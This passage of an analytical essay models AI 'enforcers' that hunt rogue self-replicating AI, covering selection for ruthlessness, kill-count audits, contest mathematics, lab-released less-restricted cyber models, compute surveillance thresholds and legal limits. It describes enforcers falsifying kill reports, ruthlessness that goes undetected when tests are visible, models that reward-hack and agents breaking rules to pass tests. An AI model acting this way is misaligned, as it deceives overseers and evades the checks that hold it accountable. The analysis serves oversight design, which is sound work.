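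Brennan and colleagues compare this with an agent that learns from experience how often humans reward breaking the rule in each kind of situation. This agent won't break the rule just because a task is valuable, but later training can undo what it learned. Suppose that humans have rewarded restraint 100 times in some situation, and the agent then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. Most of its copies still keep the rule until the agent has met the situation another 100 times. But if someone checks one copy's decision at each encounter, they will more likely than not find a violation within 12 encounters. If humans had rewarded restraint 1,000 times, the figures would be 1,000 and 37. Checking 100 copies at each encounter would reduce the 37 to 4. Retraining enforcers on the number of rogue systems they destroy would place them in an environment that rewards only the task.

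A hard prohibition avoids both problems, because the agent can neither outweigh it nor unlearn it, but it allows no exceptions. The model eliminates every copy that makes the unrewarded choice, so if humans turn out to want the forbidden action in 5 per cent of cases, a population that never takes it lasts 20 cases on average. Real operators could amend the rule. Prohibitions work best for acts that humans can define in advance, such as cutting power to a hospital. A rule such as "never destroy a harmless system" works less well, because the enforcer still has to judge which systems are harmless.

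### Independent audits of kills

Audits make discovery more likely. If auditors examine one kill in ten and recognise 80 per cent of the false ones among them, *d* is 0.08 and the penalty has to exceed 11.5 points. If they examine half of all kills, it has to exceed only 1.5 points.

Auditors need to see what the enforcer destroyed. Once a program is gone, the enforcer's own report may be all that remains, and an enforcer that wants credit has a reason to falsify it. Something outside the enforcer's control would have to copy each target and its surroundings before the enforcer acted. Even these copies would not expose code the enforcer had planted earlier, and the agency would then have a dangerous archive of working rogue systems.

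Auditors can also compare the kill count with a measure that enforcers do not supply. The US Army had a count of captured weapons that should have cast doubt on its body count, but no one with authority wanted to question it. An agency could check whether infections reported by machine owners fell as kills rose. This would also catch an enforcer that let outbreaks grow, but it depends on owners noticing infections that rogue systems try to hide.

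### Choosing on several traits at once

Breeders who want more milk without losing fertility select on an index that combines both traits. An agency could likewise rank enforcers by kills minus *b* times ruthlessness, with both measured in standard deviations. The covariance between this index and ruthlessness is 0.3 − *b*, so setting *b* to 0.3 stops ruthlessness from rising. Kills still rise by 1.67 standard deviations a round, less than 5 per cent below the 1.755 gained without the penalty for ruthlessness.

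Random errors in measuring ruthlessness have little effect on this result. If half the variation in the measurements is noise, the same index still holds average ruthlessness steady, and kills improve by 1.60.

The problem is much worse if tests detect only one kind of ruthlessness. Suppose a second kind goes undetected, the two are unrelated to each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with kills. The index stops the detected kind from rising, but the undetected kind now rises by 0.55 standard deviations a round, slightly faster than the 0.53 under selection for kills alone. Enforcers can no longer rank highest through detected ruthlessness, so those that do rank highest owe more of their success to the undetected kind. To prevent this, humans would have to observe how enforcers treat bystanders when the enforcers have no sign that anyone is testing them.

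## Whether enforcers come to resemble the systems they hunt

An agency that ranks enforcers by kills can make them ruthless whatever their opponents do. Opponents might also push enforcers in that direction themselves. The argument has three premises:

1. Rogue lineages use any tactic that works, including tactics that harm bystanders.
2. Enforcers that refuse to use some of these tactics lose more contests.
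3. When enforcers lose, their operators loosen the restraints, or selection favours enforcers that were less restrained to begin with.

If all of this is true, the two sides will come to behave alike.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives some support to the idea that operators would loosen the restraints. It argues that competition can push companies and militaries to deploy unsafe AI even when this is in nobody's interest. The argument concerns rivalry between humans, but an agency losing to a rogue lineage would face similar pressure.

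A rogue lineage is one that runs without authorisation, and it is not necessarily ruthless. An escaped copy of a commercial model might still refuse many of the things it refused before, and a lineage that survives by hiding has reason to avoid tactics that crash machines. Competition between lineages might weaken these limits, but that would take time.

An enforcer can resemble a rogue system in its capabilities, tactics or goals. Suppose a rogue system has entered a hospital's computers through a software flaw. An enforcer that can exploit the same flaw shares the rogue's capability. Some resemblance of this kind is hard to avoid, since an enforcer that doesn't understand an attack will struggle to detect it. If the enforcer breaks in without the hospital's consent, it shares the rogue's tactics too. That is enough to hurt the hospital, even if the enforcer has a different goal and leaves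 after deleting the rogue copy.

The premises imply only that enforcers would come to share the tactics of the systems they hunt. For their goals to converge too, something more would have to happen, such as training that rewards a harmful tactic and changes the model more broadly. Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that this is possible, because a model that learned to cheat on programming problems also misbehaved elsewhere. The hunted systems could also come to resemble the enforcers. Hendrycks hopes that a Leviathan of cooperating AI systems would domesticate the others.

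### What restraint costs in a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests gives a way to estimate how much restraint costs. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the enforcer spends effort *x* and the rogue system spends *y*, the enforcer wins with probability

*P* = *x*/(*x* + *y*).

Let *V<sub>E</sub>* and *V<sub>R</sub>* be the stakes, or what winning is worth to the enforcer and to the rogue system, and let *c<sub>E</sub>* and *c<sub>R</sub>* be their costs per unit of effort. The enforcer's expected payoff is

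*V<sub>E</sub>x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c<sub>E</sub>x*.

It should keep adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

*V<sub>E</sub>y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c<sub>E</sub>*,

and the same step for the rogue system gives

*V<sub>R</sub>x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c<sub>R</sub>*.

In equilibrium both equations hold, so neither side can do better by changing only its own effort. Dividing the enforcer's equation by the rogue system's and rearranging gives

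*x*/*y* = (*V<sub>E</sub>*/*c<sub>E</sub>*) / (*V<sub>R</sub>*/*c<sub>R</sub>*),

and therefore

*P* = (*V<sub>E</sub>*/*c<sub>E</sub>*) / (*V<sub>E</sub>*/*c<sub>E</sub>* + *V<sub>R</sub>*/*c<sub>R</sub>*).

The outcome depends only on each side's ratio of stake to cost. With equal stakes and equal costs, each side wins half the time.

Suppose that each unit of the enforcer's effort uses computing worth 1 and does harm worth 1 to bystanders. A ruthless enforcer ignores the harm, so its cost per unit is 1, while a restrained enforcer counts it, so its cost is 2 and it wins only a third of its contests. The table assumes that the rogue system has a stake of 100 and a cost of 1.

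| Enforcer | Stake | Cost per unit | Its effort | Rogue system's effort | Chance of winning | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Restrained | 100 | 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 1/3 | 11.1 |
| Restrained, stake doubled | 200 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Restrained, better aim | 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 | 12.5 |

Doubling the stake brings the restrained enforcer's chance of winning back to a half, but only because it now fights as hard as the ruthless one. It also does as much harm. An enforcer that cares about bystanders can therefore be as dangerous as one that doesn't if it believes enough is at stake.

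Better aim can also make up for restraint. If an enforcer with better aim needs half the computing and does half the harm per unit of effort, it wins half its contests and does half as much harm as the ruthless enforcer. Cheaper computing alone helps less, because the enforcer still counts harm of 1 per unit of effort. Computing would have to be free to restore its chance of winning to a half, and the harm would then be back at 25.

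The model also covers enforcers that obey outright prohibitions. If the permitted tactics achieve only half as much per unit of effort, the enforcer's chance of winning falls to one third, just as it does when the cost doubles.

Against an opponent that copies itself, it can be decisive whether enforcers win half their contests or only a third. Suppose every rogue copy makes one new copy each round, and enforcers then contest every copy, old and new. If they win half the contests, the lineage stays the same size. If they win a third, it grows by a third each round and is almost eighteen times as large after ten rounds. An agency winning only a third would be under great pressure to loosen the restraints on its enforcers.

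All of this assumes that harmful tactics make an enforcer stronger, but crashing a hospital's network, for example, could alert the rogue system or destroy the records investigators need to find its other copies. The costs and stakes are also invented, and nobody has measured them for real enforcers.

### Worms that remove other worms

In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, someone released a second worm, Welchia, that was close to an unauthorised enforcer. Welchia got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and then tried to install Microsoft's patch to keep Blaster from coming back. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

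Microsoft said the worm did not always install the patch, and the worm's search for new machines flooded networks with traffic. In September the US State Department shut down a network for about nine hours to remove it.

Welchia shared Blaster's main capability and tactics, since it broke into machines without permission and copied itself from them. Its apparent goal was different, but it still did damage, which makes it a good example of harm from tactics alone. It is poor evidence for the rest of the argument because its author chose a self-spreading worm from the start, and nobody had tried a gentler version and seen it fail.

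Deleting a rogue program also doesn't show that a system is protecting anyone. Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, released the Netsky worm in February 2004, and some of its versions removed the rival worms Bagle and Mydoom. Netsky then kept spreading from the machines it had cleared. Its code contained insults aimed at the rival worms' creators, and the feud led to a steady stream of new versions, with about 28 of Bagle and 29 of Netsky by June.

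### A bacterial defence that kills its host

Many bacteria defend themselves with a pair of enzymes. The restriction enzyme cuts DNA wherever it finds a particular short sequence. The modification enzyme protects the cell's own DNA by putting a chemical tag on that sequence. DNA from an invading virus usually lacks the tag, so the restriction enzyme cuts it up.

The defence becomes dangerous if the cell loses the genes for both enzymes. Some of each enzyme remains, but as the cell's descendants copy their DNA, they have too little modification enzyme to tag all of it. If a chromosome had 1,000 of these sites and the enzyme tagged 99 per cent of them, ten would still be exposed. The leftover restriction enzyme cuts the chromosome at the exposed sites, and the cell dies unless it can repair the damage. *IS-Linked Movement of a Restriction-Modification System* calls this post-segregational killing.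 *The other face of restriction* credits the biologist Ichizo Kobayashi's laboratory with clear examples of it, in which the host becomes "addicted" to its own defence.

An enforcer could become hard to remove in much the same way. If it held the only working keys to the machines it protected, shutting it down would lock out their owners. This could happen without the enforcer wanting it or changing its targets. The bacterial case doesn't depend on a tougher enemy either, since killing cells that have lost the genes doesn't help the enzymes cut up viruses. The convergence argument therefore leaves out a way for defenders to become dangerous.

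Biologists disagree about how selfish these systems are. *Base-excision restriction enzymes*, a 2023 review, describes many lines of evidence that they behave as mobile genetic elements, which spread within and between genomes much as viruses do. *The interplay of restriction-modification systems with mobile genetic elements* (Oliveira, Touchon and Rocha, 2014) surveyed 2,261 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes. It found that the systems are rare in plasmids (small pieces of DNA that often move between cells) and in viruses that have settled into bacterial genomes, which is hard to explain if the systems are purely selfish. It also found that bacteria often lose the genes completely, so they can escape the addiction.

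*The other face of restriction* explains that a cell can escape by disabling the restriction gene first. The danger is smaller still in Type I systems, because the protein that cuts DNA works only when assembled with the protein that tags it. Engineers could likewise build an enforcer's destructive tools to stop working when the component that holds its authorisation is missing.

### The same weapon under different control

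The immune system's killer cells use a protein called perforin to make holes in infected or cancerous cells. Some bacteria use toxins to make holes in animal cells. According to *Structure of a membrane-attack complex/perforin (MACPF) family protein*, 30 to 50 molecules of such a toxin join into a ring on the target's surface and open a pore. The part of perforin that forms the pore has the same basic shape as its counterpart in these toxins, although *Conformational Changes during Pore Formation by the Perforin-Related Protein Pleurotolysin* reports no detectable similarity between the two families' amino-acid sequences.

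Killer cells control the weapon quite differently. A killer cell stores perforin in small packets and, once it recognises a target, releases them into the narrow gap between the two cells, according to *Perforins Expression by Cutaneous Gamma Delta T Cells*. A defender can therefore carry much the same weapon as an attacker without attacking the same targets.

Perforin is weaker evidence about how arms races turn out. Researchers describe the resemblance as homology, meaning descent from a common ancestor, so the two sides may have inherited the weapon rather than converged on it. Related proteins also help malaria parasites invade cells, and others play a part in embryo development, which involves no enemy.

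### Police with military equipment

Evidence from policing bears on whether harsher methods win more often. In *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, Mummolo (2018) studied SWAT teams, which are police units with military-style weapons, training and command. He used data on about 9,000 American police agencies from 2000, 2004 and 2008. About 29 per cent of them gained or lost a SWAT team in that period, so he could compare the same agency with and without one.

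In his simpler model, violent crime rose by 6.5 per cent when an agency acquired a team. When he allowed each agency to follow its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He found no evidence that the teams reduced killings of officers or assaults on them. In Maryland, which required its agencies to record every deployment, a 10 per cent increase in deployments changed crime and assaults on officers by less than 1 per cent. Assaults fell slightly when he gave larger agencies more weight.

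Some earlier studies found that giving police military equipment reduces crime. Mummolo's *Re-evaluating police militarization* discusses two newer studies that attribute much of this result to poor data. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande also used a natural experiment in which the Obama administration ordered agencies to return certain weapons and vehicles. Losing them had no discernible effect on crime or officers' safety.

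These results count against the idea that restraint always loses, but they don't settle the matter for rogue AI. A rogue AI might copy itself every few minutes, which criminals cannot do. Agencies also did not acquire SWAT teams at random, so other differences between agencies could explain the results. In addition, the police had come to resemble soldiers rather than the criminals they were pursuing.

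The Maryland teams' deployment record is perhaps more worrying. Of about 8,200 deployments from fiscal year 2010 to 2014, 91 per cent were to serve search warrants and fewer than 5 per cent involved a barricaded suspect. Officers forced their way in on 68 per cent of deployments and fired shots on 1.2 per cent. Deployments were also more frequent in areas with more Black residents, and in three large jurisdictions this held after Mummolo controlled for local crime. AI enforcers with harsh powers meant for national emergencies might likewise use them on routine infections, and the harm might fall mostly on certain groups of owners.

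Harsh methods can also reduce public support for a defender. In one of Mummolo's experiments, 4,465 people read a news article with a photograph of police officers. Support for extra patrols in their own neighbourhoods was 3.2 points lower on a 100-point scale among those who saw officers with assault rifles and an armoured vehicle than among those who saw officers in ordinary uniform. The effect was small, but it came from a single photograph. Enforcers would rely on owners to report infections and give them access, so a loss of trust would make their work harder.

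### Looser safeguards for cyber defenders

AI developers are already loosening restraints for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI set up its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and later gave its most trusted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests. The next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, arrived in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it much more capable. In one example, a user asked for a test of an attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered a safer check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a practice system. The full version that followed was more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* reports that it scored 85.6 per cent on the CyberGym security benchmark,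 against 81.8 for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or chain several exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. In one example, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused a request for a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without triggering the computer's password prompts, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

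OpenAI's reasons closely match the convergence argument. It expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and wants to equip defenders first. It was also responding to researchers who had complained about refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. So operators may loosen restraints merely because they expect to lose. The benefit was mixed, since GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the ordinary model at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks it did worse because the model sometimes wrote shorter reports.

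Anthropic has similarly let security teams apply since October for three levels of access with "reduced blocking classifiers", the filters that stop risky requests, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model for vetted organisations is the same underlying model as the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but the two have different safeguards, so the difference is in the control, as with perforin.

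People direct these models at systems they have permission to test, and the developers check users' identities and monitor their activity, so the models are not enforcers. There is also no sign in these accounts that the models' goals have changed. But OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, and it advises users to run them away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. An enforcer that hunted rogue systems across the internet could not follow this advice.

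### Winning without a fight

Defenders do not have to match a rogue system's tactics if they can win by other means. Most owners want the rogue system gone, which gives real defenders an advantage missing from the contest model, where enforcers fight every rogue copy on equal terms. Owners can patch their machines, change passwords and disconnect infected servers. Microsoft published a patch for Blaster's flaw 26 days before the worm appeared, and neither Blaster nor Welchia could use that flaw to enter a patched machine.

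Let *s* be the number of new machines that each rogue copy infects in a round. If enforcers then win a fraction *P* of their contests, the lineage changes in size each round by a factor of

(1 + *s*)(1 − *P*).

When *s* is 1 and restrained enforcers win a third of their contests, the factor is 4/3, as before. If owners patch 60 per cent of the vulnerable machines and *s* falls in proportion to 0.4, the factor drops to 0.93, and the lineage shrinks by half in ten rounds. If nobody patched anything, ruthless enforcers that win half their contests would only hold the lineage steady, so in this example they do worse than restrained enforcers helped by owners.

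Withdrawing access works similarly. Suppose nobody patches anything, but owners and cloud companies disconnect a fraction *d* of the infected machines each round, before the enforcers arrive. The factor becomes 2 × (1 − *d*) × 2/3, which is below 1 if *d* is more than a quarter.

Developers are building tools for this approach too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only the results of the model's work, such as a patch or an alert, and cannot direct the model themselves. A human must approve every patch in Anthropic's own scanning service. OpenAI adds that network companies can block likely routes of attack while owners wait for a fix.

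The main difficulty is speed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that models can now find so many flaws that the bottleneck in cybersecurity is verifying, disclosing and patching them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could let an attacker gain greater privileges. A rogue lineage that found such a flaw first would push *s* back up until owners patched it. To find flaws before rogue systems do, defenders need models that are good at attacking, so this approach still involves convergence in capability, though it makes convergence in tactics less necessary.

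Patching also doesn't help against someone who deliberately runs a rogue lineage on their own machines. A cloud or network company would have to cut those machines off, and to do that it would need to know what they were running.

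## Why preventing rogue AI leads towards surveillance and control of computing

Somebody has to inspect a machine to find out what it is running, and nobody knows in advance which machines need inspecting. An enforcer that tries to prevent outbreaks of rogue AI therefore has a reason to ask for access to all of them. Its mandate could grow without any change in its values, as long as officials kept agreeing to its requests.

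### Why prevention looks better than pursuit

A rogue lineage can regrow from one surviving copy. Suppose it has 10,000 copies and enforcers have a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting each one, independently of the others. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none survive is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance of deleting them all, enforcers could miss only about one copy in 95,000. If the number of copies doubles every hour, a single survivor becomes 10,000 copies again in under 14 hours.

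The remedies for a rogue AI lineage that has already spread are also terrible. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground with the electromagnetic pulse. By his rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike. He concluded that prevention is paramount because reliable countermeasures are lacking. But he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusion applies less to small outbreaks that enforcers catch early.

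Prevention has a large advantage over pursuit only if surviving copies can also multiply. In the earlier example where owners patched 60 per cent of vulnerable machines, the lineage shrank by 7 per cent a round, so a missed copy would usually die out. Where copies can multiply, enforcers would want to catch the first one, which could be on any machine able to run it.

### How fast the threshold falls

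The computing needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the five-year factor is 7,776.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any closely networked computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. After five years of threefold annual gains, about 410 such chips could do the same job. With sixfold annual gains, 13 could, and they would fit in two ordinary AI servers.

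These rates are uncertain, and compounding magnifies the uncertainty. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, a rate of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, that range implies a fall of between 20-fold and 4,096-fold. A rate of 6 a year is slightly above the top of the range. The estimate also concerns training, whereas a stolen model only has to be run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of running a model of a given standard had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips.

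How many more machines enforcers would have to watch depends on how many small clusters there are for each large one. A simple assumption is that if the threshold falls by a factor of *F*, the number of clusters above it grows from *N*<sub>0</sub> to

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> × *F*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *α* is larger when small clusters are more common. If *α* is 1, a threshold ten times lower takes in ten times as many clusters. The table starts from an invented figure of 100 clusters.

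| *α* | Clusters after a 243-fold fall | Clusters after a 7,776-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,560 | 8,820 |
| 1 | 24,300 | 777,600 |
| 1.5 | 379,000 | 69 million |

An agency could probably inspect 1,560 clusters, but inspecting 69 million would be a different kind of task. Public data are not enough to determine which row is most accurate. Epoch AI's 2025 data set of about 500 AI supercomputers covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global AI supercomputer capacity, and smaller clusters are harder to count. The formula also leaves out growth in the clusters themselves, and it fails once an ordinary laptop passes the threshold, because hundreds of millions of machines then pass it almost at once.

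### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose enforcers scan 10 million workloads (separate computing jobs), 10 of which are rogue. The detector catches all 10 but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which produces about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of workloads correctly.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

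*πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*],

where *π* is the share of workloads that are rogue, *s* is the chance that the detector flags a rogue one, and *f* is the chance that it flags a harmless one. Here *π* is one in a million, so *f* would also have to be about one in a million for half the alarms to be real. If the number of workloads grew 243-fold and there were still only ten rogue ones, each scan would produce 2.4 million false alarms.

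If a human needed half an hour to review each alarm, the original 10,000 would take 5,000 hours. With daily scans, that would require 625 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Officials could avoid this work by letting enforcers isolate every flagged machine immediately, but that would stop about 1,000 harmless workloads for each rogue one.

A second test could remove many of the false alarms. If its errors were as rare as the first detector's and independent of them, only about 10 false alarms would remain. But some harmless activity, such as a security researcher's experiment with self-copying code, might well set off both tests. If the second test cleared only 90 per cent of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain.

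A better second test usually needs better information. The first test might use only a machine's power consumption and network traffic, while the second might require access to the program and its data. An enforcer that wanted to spare bystanders would therefore have a good reason to ask for deeper access, which could widen its mandate. Officials might want the same records for other purposes, such as attribution (working out who was responsible for an attack). Participants in the RAND exercise on a rogue-AI cyberattack identified attribution as a key need.

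### Bostrom's case for universal surveillance

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives are diverse enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output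 that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could remove these materials from circulation, and punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. A state could survive only by intercepting every attempt, which would require watching everyone. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each citizen wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to a human officer, who can call the wearer or send a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, the scheme would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

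He also argues that waiting is dangerous, because such a system would take years to build, while a black ball might come with only days or hours of warning. A state could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused, but he accepts that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and showing each official only the information they need.

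A rogue AI that could run on any laptop would resemble the easy bomb, because the materials would be everywhere and one failure might be enough to cause a disaster. But a bomb destroys a city immediately, whereas a rogue AI has to spread before it can do comparable damage. Defenders have some time to respond after the first failure, so they may not need to prevent every failure.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that it gives a reason for more surveillance, roughly in proportion to its probability, but he does not judge whether surveillance would be desirable overall and deliberately says little about the drawbacks. His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer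 monitoring of certain biology laboratories.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, mainly discuss Nathan Sears's work, but they treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of an uncritical embrace of security thinking. They distinguish a threat, which has a direct causal path to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. They argue that if governments treat risks as threats, emergency measures can spread much further than anyone originally wanted. They also warn that a global security elite might pursue its own interests in humanity's name. In these terms, the prevention argument moves an enforcer's attention from threats, such as a server running a rogue copy, to risks, such as a server that could run one.

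The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw. He proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that people can identify dangerous ones before anyone builds them. For AI, such a map might show which capabilities would soon run on which machines, though it would probably be rough, given the range from 20-fold to 4,096-fold.

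Ćirković also worries that oppressive surveillance could create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but heavy-handed inspections could plausibly lead some owners to hide their machines, which would make later inspections harder.

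### A terrorism power that went to drug cases

Bostrom's argument covers only acts that nearly everyone opposes, but a power granted for one purpose can later be used for others. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let investigators search a property secretly and tell the owner later. Supporters presented this power as a tool against terrorism.

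The Justice Department counted 47 such searches up to April 2003. In the 2013 fiscal year, the federal courts' administrative office counted 11,129 requests, including requests to extend the period of secrecy. Of these, 9,401 concerned drugs and 51, less than half of 1 per cent, concerned terrorism. Comparing the two totals exaggerates the growth because the early figure did not include extensions, but this doesn't affect the split between drugs and terrorism in 2013.

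The section covered any federal crime, so the investigators did not have to break the law or change their aims, though a judge had to approve each warrant. Likewise, an agency that built a system to inspect workloads for rogue AI could lawfully use it against copyright infringement or unlicensed gambling if the statute were broad enough.

### Legal thresholds

The simplest limit is a fixed number. An enforcer with authority only over clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second may not inspect a laptop, however efficient software becomes. This stops the mandate from growing, but the limit gives less protection as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year for five years, a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips will have more than enough computing power for the capability that first worried officials, but it will be only about a hundredth of the minimum size the enforcer may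 inspect.

Officials would then have to accept the gap or lower the threshold. The European Union's AI Act provides for this problem. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. That rule places duties on developers and gives no one a right to search private machines, so lowering its threshold takes away little of the public's privacy, much less than lowering an inspection threshold would.

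### Checking chips by sample

Inspectors might be able to verify what chips are doing without reading everything on them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the training records the owner had declared, leaving most data private.

Sampling works well while forbidden workloads are large. Suppose one uses *k* chips in a fleet of 100,000, and an inspector who examines any of them will recognise it. If inspectors examine a fraction *φ* of the fleet at random, their chance of catching it is about

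1 − (1 − *φ*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *k* is 1,000, examining 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of detection. After a 243-fold fall in the threshold, the same workload needs only about 4 chips, and inspectors must examine about 53,000 to have the same chance. If it fits on one chip, they must examine 95,000. They are then inspecting nearly every chip, so sampling no longer protects much privacy. Cryptographic methods might still limit what inspectors learn from each chip, but owners would have to install them on almost every machine.

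### Hardening machines instead of watching them

Owners can patch their computers without telling anyone what they run on them, so hardening can protect a growing number of computers without giving anyone more authority. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends protecting model weights and making systems secure by design. Guarding weights is especially efficient because a model's developer may hold them in only a few places, even if millions of computers could run a stolen copy.

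Better defences can also offset the falling threshold. Lennart Heim and two colleagues pointed out in 2023 that efficiency gains also help the owners of the largest clusters, who can use them to reach new capabilities first. If defenders use this lead well, a model that was dangerous five years ago may no longer be able to break into anything. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, but better defences each year double the computing that a rogue system needs to survive. The threshold then falls only 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. If defences tripled the requirement each year, the threshold wouldn't fall at all.

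Hardening fails against owners who want to host a rogue system. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be impossible to deter. If one cluster owner in a million would shelter a rogue lineage, 100 clusters would almost certainly include no such owner, but 69 million would include about 69. Guarding weights also fails once outsiders can train an equally capable model on a few chips, or when a developer publishes the weights. So hardening can greatly reduce the need to watch machines, but part of that need returns if the threshold is low enough.

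### Enforcers that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a restraint on the enforcers. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and fear that a government staffed with them would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed with people, who sometimes refuse illegal orders.

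Older proposals would have translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal text with some reliability. Future agents could look up new cases and consult lawyers when the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues also explain that suing the responsible humans afterwards is not enough, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

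An enforcer of this kind whose mandate covered only infected servers would not seize a data centre, even if a minister told it to. Officials who wanted it to do more would have to change the law, which is usually slower and more public than changing an instruction. Such an enforcer is difficult to build. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents may not follow the law by default, and instructing them to follow it may not be enough, since many of Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule when they could not otherwise pass a test.

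Even an enforcer that followed the law perfectly would carry out every search that a broad statute allowed, as the investigators could with their drug warrants. The statute's wording matters even more when the threshold is falling. If it authorised inspection of "any computer able to run a dangerous model", the enforcer could go from lawfully inspecting 100 clusters to lawfully inspecting millions of private machines, without a vote or any change in how it interpreted the law. Legislators could prevent this by capping the number of machines that enforcers may inspect each year. They would then have to vote for each expansion, though they might do so readily after a serious outbreak.

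## Human control of the enforcers' computing and money

Legislators can limit the enforcers' computing and money, as well as the machines they may inspect. Governments have long faced the same problem with armies, because a force strong enough to protect its rulers is also strong enough to overthrow them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites an estimate that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

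A ruler might pay soldiers so well that they have no reason to rebel. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, studied how governments build and control an army they know might turn on them. In McMahon and Slantchev's summary, a ruler whose subjects fight bitterly over public spending cannot credibly promise a high enough wage to an army of the ideal size, so she keeps a smaller one and accepts weaker defences. McMahon and Slantchev object that this cannot explain why coups happen, since the ruler in the model always avoids them.

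### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

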